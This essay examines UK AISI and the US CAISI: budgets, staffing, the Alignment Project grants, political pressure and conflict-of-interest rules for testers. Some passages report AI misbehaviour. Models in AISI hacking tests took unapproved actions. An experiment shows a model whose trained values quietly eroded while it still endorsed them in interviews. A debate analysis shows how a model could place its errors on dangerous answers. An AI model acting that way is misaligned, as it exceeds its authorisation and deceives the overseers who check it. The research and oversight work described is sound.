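When Irving was deciding whether to join UK AISI, most of its technical work was on evaluations. He asked what he would do there if other people were already doing the evaluations, and when someone asked what he thought, he wrote a long list on the whiteboard. He then spent most of his time on safety cases for loss of control, mapping out arguments for models ranging from those too weak to do severe harm to those strong enough for misalignment to be a worry. This work is closer to foundational research than to testing, and it seems to have entered the institute's programme partly because Irving,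 a senior recruit, wanted to do it.

### Money, staff and secrecy in Britain

Many of UK AISI's technical staff took a pay cut to join, according to the column in Mint. They came from universities and safety organisations as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The column puts the institute's budget at about £66 million a year and says the government gave it £240 million in 2025. That is more than three and a half times the annual budget, so it presumably covers several years.

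If each technical employee costs £200,000 a year with overheads, a hundred of them cost £20 million, which leaves over two-thirds of the UK institute's budget for other staff, computing and outside research. The US centre's whole budget would pay for 40 people at $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing.

In October 2026 the British government promised UK AISI another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over three years, that would raise its annual budget by about 60 per cent. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, had asked for the increase, and its *Budget Bytes* calls the institute a genuine source of technical expertise. Companies have good reasons to want a respected tester that, unlike a regulator, can't fine them.

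UK AISI publishes unflattering information about companies and sometimes about itself. During its own hacking tests in July 2026, models took actions nobody had approved. The institute disclosed the incident, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later analysed what Anthropic's model had done. Individual employees are much less free to speak because they work under strict non-disclosure agreements. According to the column in Mint, they privately worry about new systems, and many want more government intervention. A researcher who moves from a university to UK AISI learns far more about unreleased models but gives up most of her freedom to talk about them.

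### The Alignment Project

UK AISI also pays outsiders to do foundational research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of just over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

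AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two problems for the fund: stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and designing systems that don't try. AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* explains that the institute deliberately looked for projects in areas it thought the safety community underrated. These include computational complexity, the branch of mathematics that studies how hard problems are to solve, because the institute thinks strong assurance will need proofs as well as experiments. Choosing underrated areas follows the argument that public money should go to research that companies neglect.

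The part of the agenda on learning theory, the mathematical study of how systems learn from data, shows what a government might want from such work. AISI's *Learning Theory* asks, for example:

- whether measures from singular learning theory can predict when a model will suddenly become more capable or less honest;
- how quickly a model forgets its safety training when someone trains it further, and whether anyone can prove an upper limit;
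- whether developers can learn, before a costly training run ends, that the model is likely to start scheming.

Answering the question about forgetting would help regulators immediately, because with a proven limit, they would know how much further training a model could have before its old test results were no longer valid.

In debate, a method Irving helped to invent, AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge answers too difficult to check directly. For some versions of debate, researchers have proved, under certain assumptions, that training will make a model honest in all but a small fraction of cases, but nobody can tell from the proof which cases those are.

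Suppose a model gives a million answers, of which 100 could cause serious harm if they were wrong, and ε is 0.001. The model may then give 1,000 wrong answers. If those errors fall at random, the chance that at least one of them is among the 100 dangerous answers is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or a little under 10 per cent. If the model or an attacker can choose where the errors fall, all 100 dangerous answers can be wrong and the guarantee still holds. AISI asks whether anyone can restrict what a system is able to do in those remaining cases. A regulator who read only that a model was "provably honest 99.9 per cent of the time" would have no idea that this question was open.

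AISI received more than 800 applications for alignment research funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the institute shortlisted 101 of them, helped those applicants improve their plans, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. In February 2026 the institute announced 60 grants, which ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. By then, new partners had brought the total funding to £27 million.

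The announcement highlights three projects. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model a training run will produce. Economists led by Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI, including to what happens when a system's designers can make it forget. The non-profit LawZero is building "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. The Stanford and economics projects are use-inspired basic research in Stokes's sense, while LawZero's is partly an attempt to build a product.

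Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero and also sits on the fund's advisory board, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Reviewers and a separate moderation board assessed the proposals, so this doesn't mean he had any say over LawZero's grant. His two roles are another example of how few senior people this field has.

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support the fund. Company money is less worrying here than in a direct grant, because the company doesn't pick the project. But UK AISI tests models from some of the same companies that help fund its research programme. The money matters much more to the programme than to the companies, so the institute has more to lose from a dispute.

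UK AISI had said it would open a second round of funding in summer 2026. By August, it said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. This uncertainty is a weakness of government funding for theory, because a mathematician who hires a doctoral student commits to three years or more and can't plan around a fund that may not reopen.

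### An experiment on instilled values

The fund's first grants are less than a year old, and most foundational projects take longer than that. Meanwhile, a recent experiment has addressed one question on the fund's agenda, which is when a model that behaves well in training will stop doing so in new situations. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) examined a method in which developers give a partly trained model many documents about how it should behave. The developers hope the model will absorb the principles and follow them in situations its later training never covers.

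Researchers invented a world in which a model chooses crews for trading ships. They trained one model on 190 million tokens of text about a charter of rules for the job. They then gave it 8,192 worked examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

They then repeated the process but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that put profit first. The model now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. In conversation, both versions showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about equally often, so an inspector who relied on interviews would have missed the change.

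The method also worked poorly for rules that a model had read about but not seen in the worked examples. The documents raised obedience to such rules from 19 to 53 per cent in one model and from 26 to 37 per cent in another. Baines and colleagues concluded that there was too little public evidence to be confident that the method solves the main difficulties of aligning powerful AI.

This research is foundational, even though it contains no mathematical proofs, and officials can use it now. A developer who claims that training documents gave its model good values should have to show how the model behaves when acting on those values means giving something up. However, the setting was artificial, and the researchers acknowledge that frontier companies may do this kind of training differently.

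UK AISI had said it would open a second round of funding in summer 2026. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. This uncertainty is a weakness of government funding for theory, because a mathematician who hires a doctoral student commits to three years or more and can't plan around a fund that may not reopen.

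### A US institute built on spare money

The US institute started with equally broad ambitions. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, planned fundamental research alongside the testing of frontier models. But in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, the Stanford political philosopher Rob Reich explains that the Commerce Department had to build the institute out of "couch change" because Congress never authorised it or gave it its own budget.

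Reich worked there from April 2024 to January 2025. By summer 2024, the team had grown to 20 or 25 people. He says one of his main qualifications was that he cost the government nothing, because Stanford lent him out during his sabbatical. US law lets an outside organisation pay someone who works full time for the government.

The institute's job was to advance the science of AI safety, design and run tests, and spread good practice at home and abroad. The science was meant to give the tests a sound basis. Reich complained that each company made up its own adversarial tests and published them as proof of responsibility, which he compared to throwing spaghetti at the wall. The institute wanted tests that others could repeat and compare.

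The companies took part voluntarily, and he thinks they were easy to persuade. They could say that someone else had checked their work, which might also help if a disaster ever led to a lawsuit. He worried that the public would treat a government test as a certificate of safety, when it covered only a few dangers, such as weapons and hacking. The institute gave information to regulators but made no rules itself.

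When he gave this account in March 2025, Reich hoped that the focus on national security would protect the institute under President Trump. It did in the sense that the institute still exists, under its third name, and its parent agency still lists research among its activities. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that the agency last changed in September 2026, lists research and development first, followed by testing, guidelines and standards. But the list doesn't show how much money goes to research, and $10 million a year doesn't buy much foundational research once an agency has paid for its tests.

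The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns got the job in April 2026 and lost it within days. The government-technology news site MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reported that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. He was a well-regarded researcher, and the British agenda on learning theory cites his work on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. His successor, Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, resigned in July. Since then the director of NIST has also been running the centre.

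Burns's removal is a discouraging sign for recruitment. Nearly all the people who know most about frontier models have worked for one of a handful of companies, and a government that treats this as disqualifying has few experts to choose from. The government may have had reason to worry about favouritism towards a former employer, but there are ordinary ways to deal with that, such as keeping an official out of decisions about that company.

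### Reporting to the White House

By November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials who wouldn't give their names said its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News, 2026). The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

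Critics worry that political appointees could change or bury the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being close to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

The new arrangement probably didn't cause the reports to stop, which complicates the critics' case. Congress was already asking in August why they had stopped, apparently before the arrangement began. Being part of the executive doesn't always prevent publication either, since UK AISI is part of a ministry and publishes regularly. But the American institute lacks UK AISI's stable leadership and has about an eighth of the budget, which makes it harder for its staff to resist pressure.

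Closeness to the White House has some advantages. A president can act on a private warning the same afternoon, and testers may write more frankly if they know that no company or journalist will read the report. But only the people who receive private advice can judge whether it was good, and nobody outside can tell whether they followed it. Closeness also gives the centre influence only while someone in the White House wants to listen. The new Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up to coordinate AI policy, has the same weakness. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority.

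Reich wanted some public bodies to practise science at a distance from party politics, and gave the Federal Reserve as an example. The Federal Reserve has a statute, its own income and governors with long fixed terms, all of which the centre lacks. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law making the centre a permanent part of NIST. Such a law would help the centre survive a change of president, but it would address the critics' worry only if it also specified when the centre must publish.

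### Ways in

A researcher who wants to work in government doesn't have to become a permanent civil servant.

| Route | Who usually pays | Usual length | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct hire | The government | Permanent, or a fixed term of a few years | Lower pay than at a company |
| Secondment | The home employer, sometimes with a government contribution | Months to a few years | The expert will go back to an employer with its own interests |
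| Fellowship | A foundation or scientific society | One or two years | The funder may have views on policy |
| Loan from a university (US) | The university, the government or both | Up to two years, with a possible extension | Closed to company staff |

The American loan scheme, created by the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, covers universities, state and local governments and many non-profits, but not businesses. So a professor can spend a sabbatical at the centre and return to her post, as Reich did, while someone at OpenAI normally has to resign to work there. Under the EU's similar secondment scheme, national governments and other public bodies lend experts to the Commission, usually for up to four years, and keep paying their salaries.

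Fellowships suit people who know the technology but have never worked in policy. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973 and now also places them in federal agencies. The funding of fellowships can be contentious. In 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and agencies through another organisation, and critics accused Open Philanthropy of steering lawmakers' attention towards distant catastrophes. An office with no technical staff may rely heavily on one fellow, so it should at least know who funds that fellow.

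Pay is the most obvious obstacle to direct hiring. In 2025, UK AISI advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, including a special allowance on top of civil service salaries. The ordinary US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 that year. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much, often partly in shares. Reich was impatient with colleagues for thanking each other for the sacrifice. He told them they were working in the legitimate institutions of a democracy on the century's most consequential technology, and asked whether they would rather be at a start-up. That argument may inspire people who have savings, but it doesn't help others repay their student loans.

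Security checks and citizenship rules also exclude some researchers. UK AISI prefers people who can pass a counter-terrorism check, which normally requires three years' residence in Britain, and the next level up normally requires five. US agencies generally give permanent jobs only to citizens. These rules make sense for people who may handle instructions for making a pathogen, but they exclude many of the best AI researchers because the field is unusually international.

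### Conflicts of interest

US officials commit a crime if they work on a matter that affects their own finances or those of their spouse or a company with which they are discussing a job. A former employee of an AI company who still owns shares in it would have to sell them, get a waiver or stay out of matters that affect the company. A separate rule normally keeps new officials out of specific cases involving a former employer for a year, unless their agency decides otherwise. Stepping aside in this way would be a minor inconvenience in a large department, but the director of a small centre that tests models from about half a dozen companies would be unable to do a good part of the job.

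Other rules apply when officials leave. Former US officials may never represent a company before the government in a specific case they worked on personally and substantially. Britain can make senior officials wait up to two years before taking certain jobs. EU officials must tell their institution about any new job they plan to take within two years of leaving, and the institution can forbid the move if the job conflicts with their old work.

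Stricter rules would also deter recruits. A young researcher might accept half her market salary for three years if she could then return to industry. If she also had to spend two years unemployed afterwards, she would probably not apply, and the government would end up depending on company staff for its expertise anyway.

### Whether a future employer gets gentler treatment

Researchers haven't yet measured whether the prospect of industry jobs influences AI officials' decisions, but there is good evidence of this effect in other fields. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied US patent examiners, who often go on to work for law firms that file patent applications. They reported in 2018 that examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Examiners were also more lenient toward other firms where they might have hoped to work, and the extra patents seemed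 to be of lower quality.

In 2015, Ed deHaan and colleagues found evidence on the other side at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. They compared the enforcement cases of lawyers who later joined private firms with those of lawyers who didn't. On the whole, the lawyers who left had been tougher, probably because law firms want to hire people who have shown they can win. However, there were some signs of softer treatment among a smaller group.

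Both findings can be true because the jobs differ. A patent examiner can please a future employer by approving a routine application, and few people will notice. A trial lawyer builds her reputation by winning in public. So the prospect of a job in industry may improve officials' work when others can judge it, but corrupt it when few people see it.

People who test AI models for the government have reasons to be both tough and lenient with developers. Finding a serious flaw makes a tester's reputation, as CAISI's experts showed when they broke into ChatGPT Agent. But a tester who hopes to work for the developer could stop a week early and truthfully report that she found nothing, which would be even harder to spot than an undeserved patent. She also has very few possible employers, so offending one would hurt her job prospects more than it would hurt those of a lawyer with hundreds of firms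 to choose from.

UK AISI and CAISI could reduce the danger without banning anyone from later jobs. They could record how long each tester spent and what she tried, have a second team repeat some of the tests that found nothing, and publish the results. They could also check whether staff who later joined a company had found fewer problems in its models than their colleagues did, much as Tabakovic and Wollmann did for patent examiners. UK AISI has only about a hundred technical staff, so it would need several years of departures before this comparison was informative, and it would have to start keeping the records now.
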